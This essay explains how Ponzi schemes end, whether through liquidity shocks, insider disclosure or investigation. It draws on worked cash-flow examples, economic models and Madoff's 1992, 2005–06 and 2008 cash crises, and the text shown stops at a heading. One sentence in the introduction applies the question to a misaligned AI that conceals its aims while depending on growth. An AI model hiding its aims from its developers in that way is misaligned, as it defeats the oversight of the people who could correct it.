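# Ponzi schemes ended by liquidity shocks rather than investigation

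## How a Ponzi scheme works and the ways it can end

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money while claiming to earn real returns. It is named after Charles Ponzi, who took in millions of dollars in Boston in 1920 by claiming to trade international postal coupons at a large profit. The method is older than Ponzi and is still used. Phelps (2025), in *June 2025 Ponzi Scheme Roundup*, counted at least eight schemes newly revealed that month.

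The operator of a Ponzi scheme owes investors more than he has, and the gap keeps growing for as long as he keeps it secret. Some operators have kept it secret for decades. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known scheme, did so despite repeated warnings to regulators, until clients caught up in the 2008 financial crisis asked for more cash than he could find. Other schemes ended because an accomplice talked, a newspaper printed a story or a regulator went to court. Anyone deciding how much to rely on investigators would benefit from knowing whether long concealments usually end because someone investigates or because the underlying structure comes under stress. The answer may also be relevant outside finance, such as when a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers intended) hides its aims while depending on continued growth.

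### What counts as a Ponzi scheme

In *Ponzi Scheme*, the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines the fraud as paying existing investors with money from new ones. Because the scheme has few or no legitimate earnings, the operator constantly needs new money. Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015), in *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?*, describe a stricter "pure" form, in which the operator never makes a legitimate investment in anything that produces income.

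Not every operator sets out to run a Ponzi scheme. On a panel of the SEC Historical Society (2012), the law professor Donald Langevoort described a person who makes promises he believes he can keep. When the venture fails and the first investors want their money, he finds it easier to pay them with money from new investors due the next day than to admit failure. Langevoort thought this described a fair number of Ponzi operators, though he was extrapolating from what is known about white-collar criminals in general.

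Economists use the term more broadly. Barlevy and Xavier (2025), in *A Model of Charles Ponzi*, note that it covers anyone who keeps repaying old debt with new debt, including a government that rolls over its bonds without ever collecting taxes. Some of these arrangements can go on forever with the knowledge of everyone involved. The legal definition depends on the lie about where the money goes, so it is the relevant one for a study of concealment. The lie may also let a scheme grow large. Barlevy and Xavier mention several hundred "smart contracts", programs on the Ethereum blockchain, whose public code showed that people would be repaid only if others joined after them. Many attracted nobody, and the rest drew stakes of a few hundred dollars on average. The comparison is loose, since some of the programmers may have written the contracts for fun.

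### What happens to 100 dollars

Suppose an operator called Marsh promises 10 percent a year from short-term loans to builders but makes no loans. Ellen gives him $100 in January, and he leaves it in a bank account that pays no interest. In December he mails her a statement with a balance of $110. He has spent none of her money, so the account still holds $100. The hidden shortfall, meaning what Marsh tells investors they own minus what the scheme actually holds, is $10.

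The next January Ben puts in $100 too. By December Ellen's balance is $121 and Ben's is $110, but the bank account holds only $200, so the shortfall is now $31. Ellen asks for everything, and Marsh sends her $121 the same week. At least $21 of that must be Ben's money. The fund paid Ellen what it promised, on time, and she will probably tell her friends. Ben's statement still shows $110, but the account now holds only $79.

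Ellen's withdrawal left the shortfall unchanged at $31. It was a redemption, the term for an investor taking out money that the operator has told them they own. A redemption cuts what Marsh owes and what he holds by the same amount, and an inflow, new money from new or existing investors, raises both by the same amount, so neither changes the shortfall. The shortfall grows when Marsh spends or loses money, whether on a house, in a bad trade, or on commissions to salespeople. It also grows when he credits returns he hasn't earned, even if he spends nothing on himself. A year later Ben's balance is $121, Marsh still holds $79, and the shortfall is $42. To hold it at $31 by honest investing, Marsh would have had to earn $11 on the $79, or about 14 percent, which is more than he promised.

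A Ponzi scheme's shortfall grows as it attracts more money, because the operator must credit false returns on every new deposit. Ponzi himself promised $150 for every $100 lent and paid his agents 10 percent, so each loan he honored in full cost him 60 percent on top of the principal, and he invested none of the money. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cunningham, Trustee of Ponzi, v. Brown et al* (1924), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Ponzi was "always insolvent and became daily more so, the more his business succeeded."

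Marsh can still pay people. Day to day, he needs a cash buffer, money he keeps on hand to meet redemptions, and the buffer lasts as long as inflows roughly match redemptions. Investors who like a fund tend to leave their money in it, and the extra $10 on Ben's first statement costs Marsh nothing beyond postage. He is insolvent from the first statement he mails, but he may not run out of cash until years later, when someone asks for money and the account is empty.

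A liquidity shock, which is a sudden rise in redemptions, a fall in inflows, or both, can bring that day forward. It can also turn into a run, in which investors rush to withdraw because others are withdrawing. Depositors may run on a bank that is sound, but Marsh could not repay everyone. The first investors to reach him would collect their false profits in full, and the last would share whatever remained. Feeder funds, which collect investors' money and pass it to another manager, add to the danger because one fund can bring in thousands of people Marsh has never met, and its manager can pull out all their money with a single letter.

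Operators can slow redemptions. According to *Ponzi Scheme*, promoters sometimes offer even higher returns to participants who leave their money in, and the SEC advises investors to treat any difficulty in cashing out as a warning sign. The higher offer delays withdrawals but makes the shortfall grow faster.

### The ways it can end

The most obvious way for a Ponzi scheme to end is by running out of cash. The SEC tells the public that Ponzi schemes "inevitably collapse", most often when recruiting becomes difficult or when many investors want their money back. "Most often" is a generalization, not a count of cases. "Inevitably" is better supported, at least in theory. In Barlevy and Xavier's model, the fraud must collapse in finite time because the amount people can invest each period is fixed while the operator's obligations keep growing.

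An operator who sees this coming can leave first. In the same model, he chooses each period whether to continue or abscond with the funds. An operator thinking clearly would leave while the account is full, well before any crisis, and the scheme would seem healthy to his investors until he disappeared. Others stay until the money is nearly gone and then confess.

An insider may talk before that, perhaps a bookkeeper, a salesman, or a partner hoping for a lighter sentence. Judging by corporate fraud more generally, insiders have little incentive to talk. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and concluded that employees who came forward seemed to end up worse off. The exception was employees who could bring a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf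 and keeps part of what it recovers. Journalists who worked on large cases did benefit, so reporters would probably pursue a famous scheme more eagerly than a small one.

A scheme can also end when a regulator's investigation exposes it. The detection hazard is the chance of this happening in each period while the scheme is still running. Barlevy and Xavier treat it as a fixed number and find that a scheme can start only if that number is low, because early investors are skeptical and join only if they expect the operator to last long enough to repay them from someone else's deposit. A fixed probability doesn't capture the effect of an investigation that finds nothing, which can leave the operator better off than before. Barlevy and Xavier recount that Ponzi received still more investment after early inquiries failed to establish fraud.

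### Three answers to "what ended it?"

Six years later, Marsh's scheme is much larger. His investors' statements add up to $50 million, but the account holds $6 million. In April the town's main employer closes. Laid-off investors withdraw $5 million in three weeks, new deposits dry up, and Marsh begins to pay late. His bookkeeper, who has been taking the angry calls, gives the bank records to the local newspaper, which prints them on June 3. Investors line up at his door the next morning. On June 10 the SEC sues, and a judge freezes the remaining money.

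The trigger, the event that made the scheme unable or unlikely to continue, was the plant closure and the redemptions that came with it. The exposing act, which made the fraud known, was the bookkeeper's disclosure through the newspaper. The legal end, meaning the arrest, lawsuit, freeze or bankruptcy that formally stopped the scheme, came on June 10. Any of these three events could correctly be described as what ended the Marsh scheme.

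In another version of the story, the plant stays open, redemptions stay low, and an SEC examiner asks Marsh's bank to confirm his balance. The bank reports $6 million, and the SEC sues on June 10. This time the examiner's inquiry is both the trigger and the exposing act, but the court docket shows the same plaintiff, date and freeze as in the first version.

Nearly every known scheme has an entry like that, whatever brought it down. The operator has committed a crime, and there is usually no real business to rescue, only leftover assets and many people with claims on them, so prosecutors, regulators or a bankruptcy court have to step in. Researchers also tend to find schemes through official files. Deason and colleagues drew their sample from SEC cases and used the date of the SEC's first court filing as the end of each scheme. This is a sensible way to fix a date, but it does not show that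 a regulator ended the scheme. The sample would also omit any operator who vanished and was never sued.

Official action often begins after someone else has discovered the fraud. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (2019) explains that SEC staff usually open a preliminary inquiry after receiving a lead, such as a whistleblower's tip, a press report or a finding from the SEC's own surveillance, and open a formal investigation if the inquiry justifies more resources. Among the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, no single kind of actor brought more than 20 percent to light, and the SEC and private lawsuits together accounted for only 10 percent of the revelations by outsiders. Those percentages probably do not apply to Ponzi schemes, because auditors, analysts and short sellers (traders who bet on a falling share price) watch large public companies, while few such outsiders watch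 a private fund like Marsh's.

Official action can also come long after exposure. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, compiled histories of 1,099 cases in which the SEC acted against financial misrepresentation, again mostly in company accounts. The SEC's first accounting enforcement release came a median of 991 days after the public first learned of the misconduct. The *New York Times* exposed false accounts at the software company Computer Associates in April 2001, and the first such release followed in January 2004. The SEC was faster than this lag suggests, because these releases tend to come late in a case and its investigation of Computer Associates began soon after the article. Regulators also have more reason to hurry with a Ponzi scheme, where the remaining money may be gone in days. Even so, a researcher who treated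 the release date as the date of discovery would typically be off by more than two and a half years.

Three questions therefore apply to each of the cases below, from Madoff's to Ponzi's own: what made the scheme unable to go on, what made the fraud known, and which official act closed it. The first, the trigger, bears most directly on whether detection or financial stress ended the scheme, and it is also the hardest to establish. An empty account does not prove that stress was the cause. If Marsh's investors had heard about the examiner's inquiry and rushed to withdraw their money, the inquiry would have caused him to run out of cash. Similarly, an insider's tip does not prove that detection was the cause if the bookkeeper spoke up only because the payments were late. It helps to ask whether the scheme could plausibly have lasted another year without the event in question, though the answer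 will often be a guess.

Recessions make it even harder to tell whether a cash shortage or an investigation ended a scheme. Deason and colleagues give two reasons to expect more schemes to unravel in a downturn. Operators are more likely to miss a payment, which may prompt existing investors to withdraw and deter new ones. Enforcement budgets also tend to rise after a stock-market bubble bursts, so regulators look harder for schemes when cash is short. A cluster of failures during a recession is therefore weaker evidence that cash shortages ended the schemes than it first appears.

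## The arithmetic of collapse

A Ponzi scheme can run out of cash without a recession, a rumor or an investigation. Suppose one has been running for some years. Investors own $100 million according to their statements, but the scheme's account holds $40 million, leaving a hidden shortfall of $60 million. Each year the operator credits every balance with 10 percent, investors withdraw 10 percent of the credited total, and new deposits bring in $15 million. The cash earns nothing, and the operator, unusually, takes nothing for himself.

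In year 1 the credit raises the balances to $110 million, and investors withdraw $11 million. After the new deposits, the operator owes $114 million and holds $44 million. The table repeats these steps, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Withdrawals | Cash at year end | Owed to investors | Hidden shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 40.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 44.0 | 114.0 | 70.0 |
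| 2 | 12.5 | 46.5 | 127.9 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 47.4 | 141.6 | 94.2 |
| 4 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 155.2 | 108.3 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 44.8 | 168.6 | 123.9 |
| 6 | 18.5 | 41.2 | 181.9 | 140.7 |
| 7 | 20.0 | 36.2 | 195.1 | 158.9 |
| 8 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 208.2 | 178.4 |
| 9 | 22.9 | 21.8 | 221.1 | 199.2 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 12.5 | 233.9 | 221.3 |
| 11 | 25.7 | 1.8 | 246.5 | 244.7 |
| 12 | 27.1 requested | 16.8 available | – | – |

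The bank balance grows for three years. Anyone who could see only that balance would think the fund healthier in year 3 than at the start, although the shortfall has risen by more than half. Withdrawals are a fixed share of investors' balances, which keep rising, so in year 4 they exceed the $15 million of deposits, and the cash falls from then on. In year 12, without any unusual event, investors ask for $27.1 million and the operator has $16.8 million, including that year's deposits.

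### When a shock is fatal

Suppose that for one year withdrawals jump to 30 percent of credited balances and deposits fall to $5 million, as they might in a recession. If this happens in year 4, investors withdraw $46.7 million and the operator ends the year with $5.7 million, though he would have failed if they had asked for 34 percent. If the same shock comes in year 8, investors ask for $64.4 million and he has only $41.2 million to pay them.

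The size of the cash buffer is a poor guide to whether the scheme will survive the shock. At the end of year 5 the operator holds $44.8 million, more than he started with. The shock would have left him with $12 million in year 1, but in year 6 the scheme would collapse because investors' claims have grown from $100 million to $169 million.

The scheme survives the shock in year 4 with a shortfall of $108.3 million, the same as it would have had without the shock. The operator now owes less, so later withdrawals are smaller, and his cash recovers a little, to about $9 million in year 6. But the scheme still fails in year 10 instead of year 12. Someone who studied only the final year would find ordinary withdrawals and deposits, and might miss the recession six years earlier that used up the buffer.

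### Two competing risks

The calculation so far assumes that no one investigates the scheme. With a detection hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance that the scheme goes undetected for 11 years and lasts until the cash runs out in year 12 is 0.95^11, or about 57 percent. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, the chance is only about 9 percent. Most of these schemes end in detection if the hazard is above about 6 percent a year.

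Ponzi schemes face what statisticians call competing risks. A scheme can run out of cash or be caught, and whichever happens first prevents the other. Which ending is more common depends on how long the cash would last as well as on how good the investigators are. A recession in year 8 would end the 70 percent of schemes still undetected if the annual chance of being caught is 5 percent, or the 21 percent still undetected if it is 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, 64 percent of schemes with only enough cash for two years would run out before anyone caught them. If most known schemes ended by running out of cash, that could therefore mean that investigators are weak, or just that most schemes are short-lived.

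This arithmetic treats the two risks as independent, which they probably aren't, since either can bring on the other.

### How fast deposits must grow

Growing deposits postpone the failure. If deposits start at $15 million and rise 5 percent a year, the scheme in the table lasts until year 16. If they rise 10 percent a year, matching the return the operator promises, his cash never falls, but he would need to attract about $1.6 billion of new money in year 50 alone.

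The general rule comes from Artzrouni (2009), in *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes*, who describes a fund by four rates: the return the operator promises (p), the return he actually earns (a), the growth rate of deposits (g), and the rate at which investors withdraw from their supposed balances (w). Let S be the cash in the fund, L the total that investors believe they own, and D the yearly flow of deposits. In slightly simplified notation, the cash and the debt then change as follows:

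dS/dt = aS + D − wL

dL/dt = (p − w)L + D

Deposits increase both a fund's cash and its debt to investors, and withdrawals reduce both. Real earnings add to the cash, while promised earnings add to the debt. The fund is a Ponzi scheme when its actual rate of return is lower than the rate it promises.

If deposits grow at a rate g that exceeds the promised return p, withdrawals eventually settle at a fraction w/(w + g − p) of deposits. This fraction is below one exactly when g is greater than p. A fund that earns nothing can therefore stay solvent as long as its deposits keep growing faster than the promised return, provided it doesn't start with too many claims against it. It meets this condition if its first withdrawals are smaller than its first deposits, as in the example, where they are $11 million and $15 million.

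If deposits grow more slowly than the promised return, the fund runs out of money unless the operator puts in a large sum of his own. That contribution can keep the fund solvent as long as its actual return exceeds the growth rate of deposits and investors withdraw quickly enough to keep what it owes them from outgrowing its earnings. Artzrouni gives the example of a manager who promises 15 percent, earns 4 percent, receives $1 million a year in deposits and pays out 12 percent of balances a year. She would have to contribute at least $275 million, and she would end up richer if she invested it for herself. Artzrouni calls this a "philanthropic Ponzi scheme."

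Withdrawals can help or hurt the fund in this exceptional case. Heavy withdrawals drain it early but reduce what it owes later. If investors withdraw little, the false returns compound until the fund can no longer pay them.

Artzrouni also fitted the model to Charles Ponzi's 1920 scheme, assuming that Ponzi promised to double investors' money in 90 days. Deposits were growing more than twice as fast as the promised return, so the modeled fund would have stayed solvent as long as that growth lasted. If deposits had instead leveled off at $200,000 a day in late July, the cash would have more than doubled before it began to fall, and would have run out about nine months later. The fit is crude because Artzrouni had to infer the withdrawal rate from figures given at Ponzi's trial. Nine months is probably too long, because the model leaves out agents' commissions and the operator's personal spending.

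A Ponzi scheme that makes investors wait before withdrawing still needs its deposits to grow. *Investing in crypto* (Perepelitsa, 2021) adds a maturity period before the first withdrawals. In a simple case where the scheme has no real earnings and investors withdraw at the promised rate after this period, it can last indefinitely only if deposits grow at least as fast as the promised return, however long the wait.

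### Lock-ups and limited pools of investors

No Ponzi scheme can recruit at a constant growth rate forever, because it eventually runs out of people. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) builds this limit into its model. The scheme's membership growth rate starts near a chosen value and falls toward zero as the pool of potential investors empties. If nobody withdraws their deposit and the fund earns nothing, the scheme's cash peaks when that growth rate has dropped to the promised return.

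Parodi's formula implies that, with initial growth of 10 percent per period, a pool ten times as large delays the peak by only about 24 periods. An operator who expands from one city to a whole country gains some time, but exponential growth exhausts the larger pool fairly quickly too.

Parodi also studies lock-ups, periods when investors may not withdraw their original deposits. Each investor receives a fixed payment every period and gets the deposit back when the lock-up ends, so the false returns do not compound as they do in the table. In one set of simulations, the fund promises 5.2 percent per period and earns 3 percent on its cash. The promoter contributes 100 units of capital and the first investors contribute 30. With a lock-up of seven periods, the fund runs out of money in period 81. With a lock-up of six, it pays everyone in full and closes, though the promoter gets back less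 than he put in. With a lock-up of five, it also pays everyone in full and the promoter makes a profit, but a smaller one than if he had invested his capital alone.

The fund collapses under the longer lock-up because it keeps more investors in the fund at once, all collecting payments, so the obligations reach a higher peak. With shorter lock-ups, the membership shrinks sooner, and the fund's real earnings eventually exceed the payments to those who remain.

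These survivals are weak evidence about ordinary Ponzi schemes, which have neither a generous promoter nor real returns. In a related version of the model based on the spread of epidemics, Parodi finds that bankruptcy is inevitable if the fund earns nothing. He also cites earlier work suggesting that a lock-up helps a real Ponzi scheme through its first months, when it has little money. Both findings could be right, since a lock-up can protect a young scheme from early redemptions while allowing larger obligations to build up later.

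### Why investors join and when the operator leaves

The models so far take deposits and withdrawals as given. Barlevy and Xavier instead ask why anyone who suspects a fraud would invest, and why an operator who could steal the money today would pay it out.

In their model a new group of investors arrives each period with a fixed amount of savings. They can earn an ordinary return on their own or hand the money to an operator who promises more. He may be genuine, with access to a real high-return investment, or an impostor. Three numbers matter most:

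- φ is the probability investors initially assign to the operator being genuine.
- z is the ordinary gross return divided by the promised gross return, where "gross" means that it includes the original dollar.
- µ is the detection hazard an impostor faces in each period after the first investment.

In a Ponzi equilibrium, everyone acts in their own interest given what the others do, and an impostor has some chance of repaying the first investors with later investors' money. Barlevy and Xavier show that such an equilibrium can exist only if φ < z and µ < (1 − z)/(1 − φ).

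Suppose a savings account pays 5 percent and the operator promises 50 percent, so z is 1.05/1.50, or 0.70. If investors think he is 80 percent likely to be genuine, they expect $1.20 back on each dollar even if an impostor would pay them nothing. That is more than the $1.05 from the savings account, so everyone invests everything immediately. An impostor then has no larger deposits to wait for, so he takes the second group's money and defaults on the first. He commits fraud without making any Ponzi payments.

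If investors see only a 40 percent chance that the operator is genuine, a genuine operator's repayments are worth just 60 cents on the dollar to them. They will invest only if an impostor would probably repay them too. At best, an impostor intends to pay and fails only if an investigation exposes him, which has probability µ. The total chance of repayment is then 0.4 + 0.6(1 − µ). This must exceed 0.70, so µ must be below 0.5. Replacing the numbers with φ and z gives the general condition.

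Enforcement therefore has an advantage over education in the model. If investigators raise µ, the risk of exposure, above 0.5, the scheme in this example cannot start. If a public campaign lowers φ from 0.4 to 0.2, the limit on µ falls only to 0.375, so a scheme with a risk below that could still attract money. A scheme that meets both conditions still may not start. The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody invests, because an investor who expects no one to come after her has no reason to join.

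### Why surviving scrutiny raises trust

Investigations in this model can expose an impostor but cannot certify an honest operator, though a period without exposure is still evidence of honesty. With φ at 0.4 and µ at 0.1, a genuine operator always gets through the first investigation and an impostor gets through 90 percent of the time. An investor who sees no exposure should therefore raise her estimate that the operator is genuine from 40 percent to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 43 percent.

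The probability that a surviving operator is genuine increases more if impostors can also abscond. If half of the impostors who escaped exposure would have run off with the money by now, an operator who is still paying is about 60 percent likely to be genuine. His reputation improves each time he survives.

This growing trust explains how a scheme with a known latest end date can start. In Barlevy and Xavier's model, the last investors join because the operator has lasted so long that they think he is probably genuine. They are the investors most confident in him, although an impostor is certain not to repay them. If they refused to join because nobody would come after them, the investors before them would refuse too, and so on back to the first, so the scheme would never start.

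### Why the operator may default first

A Ponzi operator who keeps paying investors gives up money today in the hope of stealing more later. Suppose he took in $10 million last period and promised a 50 percent return, so he now owes $15 million. If he values a dollar next period at 60 cents and sees a 10 percent chance of being exposed before he collects it, each dollar of next period's deposits is worth 54 cents to him today. He will pay the $15 million only if he expects to take in at least $27.8 million next period.

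In the simplest equilibrium, deposits rise from $10 million to $16.7 million to $27.8 million, faster than the promised return. While deposits are growing, the impostor is indifferent between paying and defaulting, so he may leave in any period, even though he still has the cash to pay. If he stays, trust eventually rises until everyone invests all their savings. Deposits can then grow no further, so he has no reason to wait. The model's scheme must therefore end in finite time, and default comes when investment peaks rather than when it falls.

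The model also predicts that schemes promising lower returns tend to last longer. A lower promise means a higher z, so trust must climb further before everyone invests. It also gives an impostor less incentive to steal early, so each period he survives is weaker evidence that he is genuine, and trust climbs more slowly. Barlevy and Xavier prove this for low detection probabilities, if the impostor is impatient enough, and confirm it numerically for the higher probabilities they tried. They note that this prediction fits prosecution records, in which schemes promising higher returns were shorter on average.

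The scheme in the table follows the same pattern for a simpler reason. If the operator credits 5 percent a year instead of 10 and attracts the same deposits, his cash lasts until year 19 instead of year 12, which gives investigators more time. With a 5 percent chance of detection each year, about 40 percent of these slower schemes would still be undetected after 18 years. Most would therefore end in detection, whereas most of the 10 percent schemes run out of cash. This assumes that a modest promise attracts as much scrutiny as an extravagant one, which seems doubtful.

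### What the model assumes away

Barlevy and Xavier say they cannot use their model to explain when and why real schemes fail. In the model, investors' incomes and the ordinary return never change, so there are no recessions. Everyone withdraws everything after one period, whereas many real investors leave their supposed profits in the fund. All investors have the same beliefs and alternatives. The operator pays no recruiting fees and faces no punishment. In the main version he also never tries to earn the money honestly, though an extension lets him make a risky investment and repay everyone if it succeeds.

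The model also cannot produce a run. An impostor who saw deposits start to fall would default immediately, and investors who learned that he was an impostor would all stop investing at once. According to Barlevy and Xavier, a run would require the operator to have a reason to keep the scheme going after deposits decline, such as hope that they will recover or that a risky bet will pay off. It would also require deposits to fall gradually, perhaps because investors hear troubling but inconclusive news. Both conditions seem fairly common in practice, so the lack of runs in the model is weak evidence that runs are unimportant.

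### Three features that expose a concealment to a run

The scheme in the table is vulnerable because its hidden debt grows, its investors can demand payment, and it depends on new money. Removing these features one at a time shows how each one makes the scheme vulnerable.

Suppose the operator stops crediting false returns but everything else stays the same. The shortfall then remains at $60 million. Investors' balances level off near $150 million, annual withdrawals settle at $15 million, matching new deposits, and the cash rises toward $90 million. A run could still break the scheme, since $90 million cannot pay $150 million of claims, but without one it could continue indefinitely. If the operator keeps crediting false returns, the shortfall keeps growing, and the scheme eventually fails even without a run.

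If investors could never withdraw, the account would gain $15 million every year however large the shortfall became, and only a disclosure or an investigation could end the scheme. Real schemes limit withdrawals with lock-ups and offers of higher returns for staying in, but investors can usually still ask for their money on some later date.

If deposits stopped at the start of year 1, the $40 million would run out in year 4, even if withdrawals stayed at their usual 10 percent. An operator with real earnings or a fortune of his own could hold out longer. Otherwise, he needs new people to keep trusting him. As Perepelitsa points out, he can try to attract their money by promising a high return, but he cannot directly control how much arrives.

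## Madoff: two cash crises survived, a third fatal

Bernard Madoff had trouble meeting redemptions in 1992, in 2005–06, and finally in 2008. Over those sixteen years, the SEC received repeated warnings about him and looked into his business five times without finding the fraud. Cash shortages and investigations therefore each threatened the scheme more than once, which makes them easier to compare.

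Madoff's New York securities firm opened in 1960, and he later chaired the NASDAQ stock market. Two of the firm's businesses traded real securities. One was a market maker, which stands ready to buy or sell shares at prices it quotes publicly, and the other traded for the firm's own profit. A third business, on a separate floor, managed clients' money and was a Ponzi scheme.

It is unclear when the fraud began. Frank DiPascali, who ran it from day to day, told the FBI that Madoff was deceiving clients by the early 1970s, according to Treasury & Risk's *CFO Tells How He Helped Madoff* (2012). But in their guilty pleas, he and Madoff said the scheme began in the 1980s or later.

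### Trades chosen after the fact

From the early 1990s Madoff told most clients that he used a strategy called split-strike conversion. He claimed to buy 35 to 50 of the large stocks in the S&P 100 index shortly before the market rose. To limit losses, he said, he bought put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level. He said he covered their cost by selling call options, whose buyers collect any gains above a higher level. After the rise, he claimed, he sold everything and held Treasury bills until the next opportunity. Real traders use this strategy, but it caps gains as well as losses, and they still have to guess when to buy.

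Madoff never made any of these trades, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2009) against DiPascali, who pleaded guilty to ten felonies that year. DiPascali chose them afterwards from published prices. Suppose a stock traded as low as $50 on Monday and reached $53 by Wednesday. On Wednesday he could record a Monday purchase at just over $50, giving the client an immediate paper profit. A computer copied the chosen trades into every account in proportion to its size and printed a separate confirmation for each stock. Some weeks later DiPascali picked a date and price for the "sale" in the same way. Madoff wanted returns of 10 to 17 percent a year, and in later years the reported returns were toward the bottom of that range.

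Most of the work went into making the records plausible. Staff checked that each invented price was within the stock's actual range that day. Accounts above $20 million appeared to trade over several days, because billions of dollars entering the market at once would have looked odd. Large investment funds had to disclose their shareholdings to the SEC every quarter, so Madoff pretended to move everything into Treasury bills just before each reporting date. He also came to worry that his record was too good, and after two articles in May 2001 questioned its consistency, he occasionally told DiPascali to invent a losing trade.

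Madoff deposited clients' money in a single account at JPMorgan Chase, known as the 703 account, and paid redemptions from it. Staff gave him a daily report of the money coming in and going out. He put any surplus into Treasury bills and other short-term investments, which served as his cash buffer.

Clients' money also kept the firm's legitimate businesses running. The SEC's *Complaint* against Daniel Bonventre, the firm's director of operations, describes more than $750 million in transfers between 1998 and 2008 that the firm recorded as its own revenue. Without the transfers, the $63.9 million profit the firm reported for 2007 would have been a loss of $39.2 million. Bonventre denied knowing about the fraud, but a jury convicted him in 2014.

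Madoff's returns were modest for a Ponzi scheme, but even at 10 percent a year, a balance doubles in a little over seven years if nobody withdraws from it. By the end, the balances on clients' statements totaled more than $64 billion.

### 1992: a lawsuit against a feeder

In the early years, accountants and financial advisers raised much of Madoff's money. Some sold notes that paid investors about 19 percent, placed the money with Madoff, who paid about 21 percent, and kept the difference. In November 1992 the SEC sued one of these feeders, Avellino & Bienes, for selling unregistered notes. The judge appointed a receiver, an outsider who takes control of a business on the court's behalf. The receiver told Madoff to close the feeder's accounts, hand over the money, and supply records of the trading.

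Madoff scrambled to find the cash while DiPascali produced records of profitable trades to match the balances. Madoff then paid the full amount, more than $300 million, and the receiver distributed it to thousands of investors.

The SEC had suspected Avellino & Bienes of running a Ponzi scheme, and the repayment seemed to settle the matter, although a Ponzi operator with enough cash would also have paid in full. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency seemed not to have considered that Madoff might have funded the repayment with other clients' money.

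Many of the repaid investors immediately reinvested, this time as direct clients of Madoff. They had just seen him return every dollar at a court's demand, which probably did more to convince them of his honesty than anything he could have said. Their return suddenly gave Madoff many hundreds of accounts, too many for his staff to invent trades for one at a time. He adopted the split-strike story partly because a computer could apply it to all of them at once.

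The SEC's lawsuit over unregistered notes caused a liquidity shock, but the SEC did not detect Madoff's fraud. Madoff raised the $300 million and came out of the lawsuit with more direct clients and a better reputation. If he had failed to raise the money, the lawsuit would have brought down his scheme.

### 2005–06: rescued by new deposits

On November 2, 2005, the clients' account at Madoff's firm held about $13 million, and the firm had to pay clients nearly $105 million over the next three business days. These figures come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Bonventre and two of the firm's programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez. The firm covered the payments from its brokerage accounts, but redemptions continued to exceed deposits for months.

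That same week a client sent the firm about $100 million of bonds to hold in his accounts. Bonventre pledged them to a bank as collateral for a $95 million loan, and the firm used the loan to pay other clients. In January 2006 he did the same with another $54 million of the client's bonds. When this was not enough, the firm paid four large redemptions from the operating account of its legitimate businesses and drew on a line of credit at a second bank.

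| Date | Event | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 2005 | Bonventre requests a loan against the client's bonds | 95 |
| January 23, 2006 | Second loan against the same client's bonds | 50 |
| January 30 | Redemption paid from the operating account | 28 |
| February 1 | Redemption paid from the operating account | 38 |
| March 31 | Draw on the line of credit | 110 |
| April 4 | Redemption paid from the operating account | 76 |
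| April 12 | Draw on the line of credit | 160 |
| April 13 | Redemption paid from the operating account | 120 |
| May 25 | Balance owed on the line of credit peaks | 342 |
| June 1–6 | Clients' account repays the bond loans and the operating account | 407 |

The timing suggests that the credit line paid for the April redemptions. The firm drew $110 million four days before the first redemption and $160 million the day before the second. Madoff had supported his trading businesses with clients' money for years, and now he used those businesses and their access to credit to keep the fraud going. An operator without a respectable firm would have found it much harder to borrow the money.

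Borrowing kept the scheme going until new deposits ended the crisis. The clients' account repaid about $407 million in the first week of June, and from then on, according to the SEC, deposits significantly exceeded redemptions.

Some insiders withdrew their money before they knew whether the scheme would survive. Bonventre took about $578,000 from his own account in April 2006, and the SEC alleged that he wanted to cash out before a collapse. O'Hara and Perez closed their accounts on April 6, taking about $976,000 and $289,000 respectively. The SEC was investigating Madoff at the time, so the two programmers may have feared detection more than the scheme running out of cash.

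In September 2006 O'Hara and Perez told Madoff that they would write no more programs to produce false records. Madoff authorized DiPascali to pay them whatever salary they demanded. They asked for about 20 percent more and got it, along with bonuses of roughly $60,000 each after tax. Their lawyers later told the jury that at the meeting the programmers had instead nervously challenged a request for code that they thought someone might abuse, according to Financial Planning's *JPMorgan’s Madoff Banker Backed $200 Million Loan in 2008*. The jury convicted both men. On either account, both had serious doubts about the business more than two years before it collapsed, and neither went to the authorities.

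### 2008: too large to borrow against

By the summer of 2008 Madoff had more than $5.5 billion in reserve, though his scheme had depended on borrowed money two years earlier. The reserve covered less than a tenth of what clients believed they owned.

Markets collapsed in September, and redemptions surged. The SEC calculated that Madoff paid out more than $6 billion in the last three months. He must have been receiving some new money, because otherwise he would have run out before December, when he still had a few hundred million dollars. The figures imply inflows of very roughly $750 million over those months.

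In the first week of December, Madoff told a senior employee that he was struggling to find cash for about $7 billion in redemption requests. In 2006 he had raised about $415 million through loans against the client's bonds and two draws on the credit line, only about 6 percent of what he now needed.

In November, Bonventre asked JPMorgan to lend Madoff's firm $200 million, twice its credit limit, with Treasury bills as collateral. Mark Doctoroff, the banker who handled the account, assured the bank's credit department that the firm was "doing well financially." The firm then dropped the request. Financial Planning reported that Doctoroff testified that he thought the bank would have approved it and that he did not know why the process had stopped.

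Most of these clients probably wanted cash because they had lost money elsewhere or feared that they would, not because they had learned anything about Madoff. If so, this was a liquidity shock but only partly a run. An honest manager with the same clients would also have faced heavy withdrawals that autumn, but he would have owned S&P 100 stocks or Treasury bills, which are among the easiest assets to sell, and could have repaid everyone at the market price.

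The calculating operator in Barlevy and Xavier's model would have disappeared in the summer with $5.5 billion. Madoff stayed and spent the money on redemptions. He may have expected to recover, since he had already done so twice. Even in December, he told the senior employee he thought he could meet the requests.

### Six complaints, two articles and five inquiries

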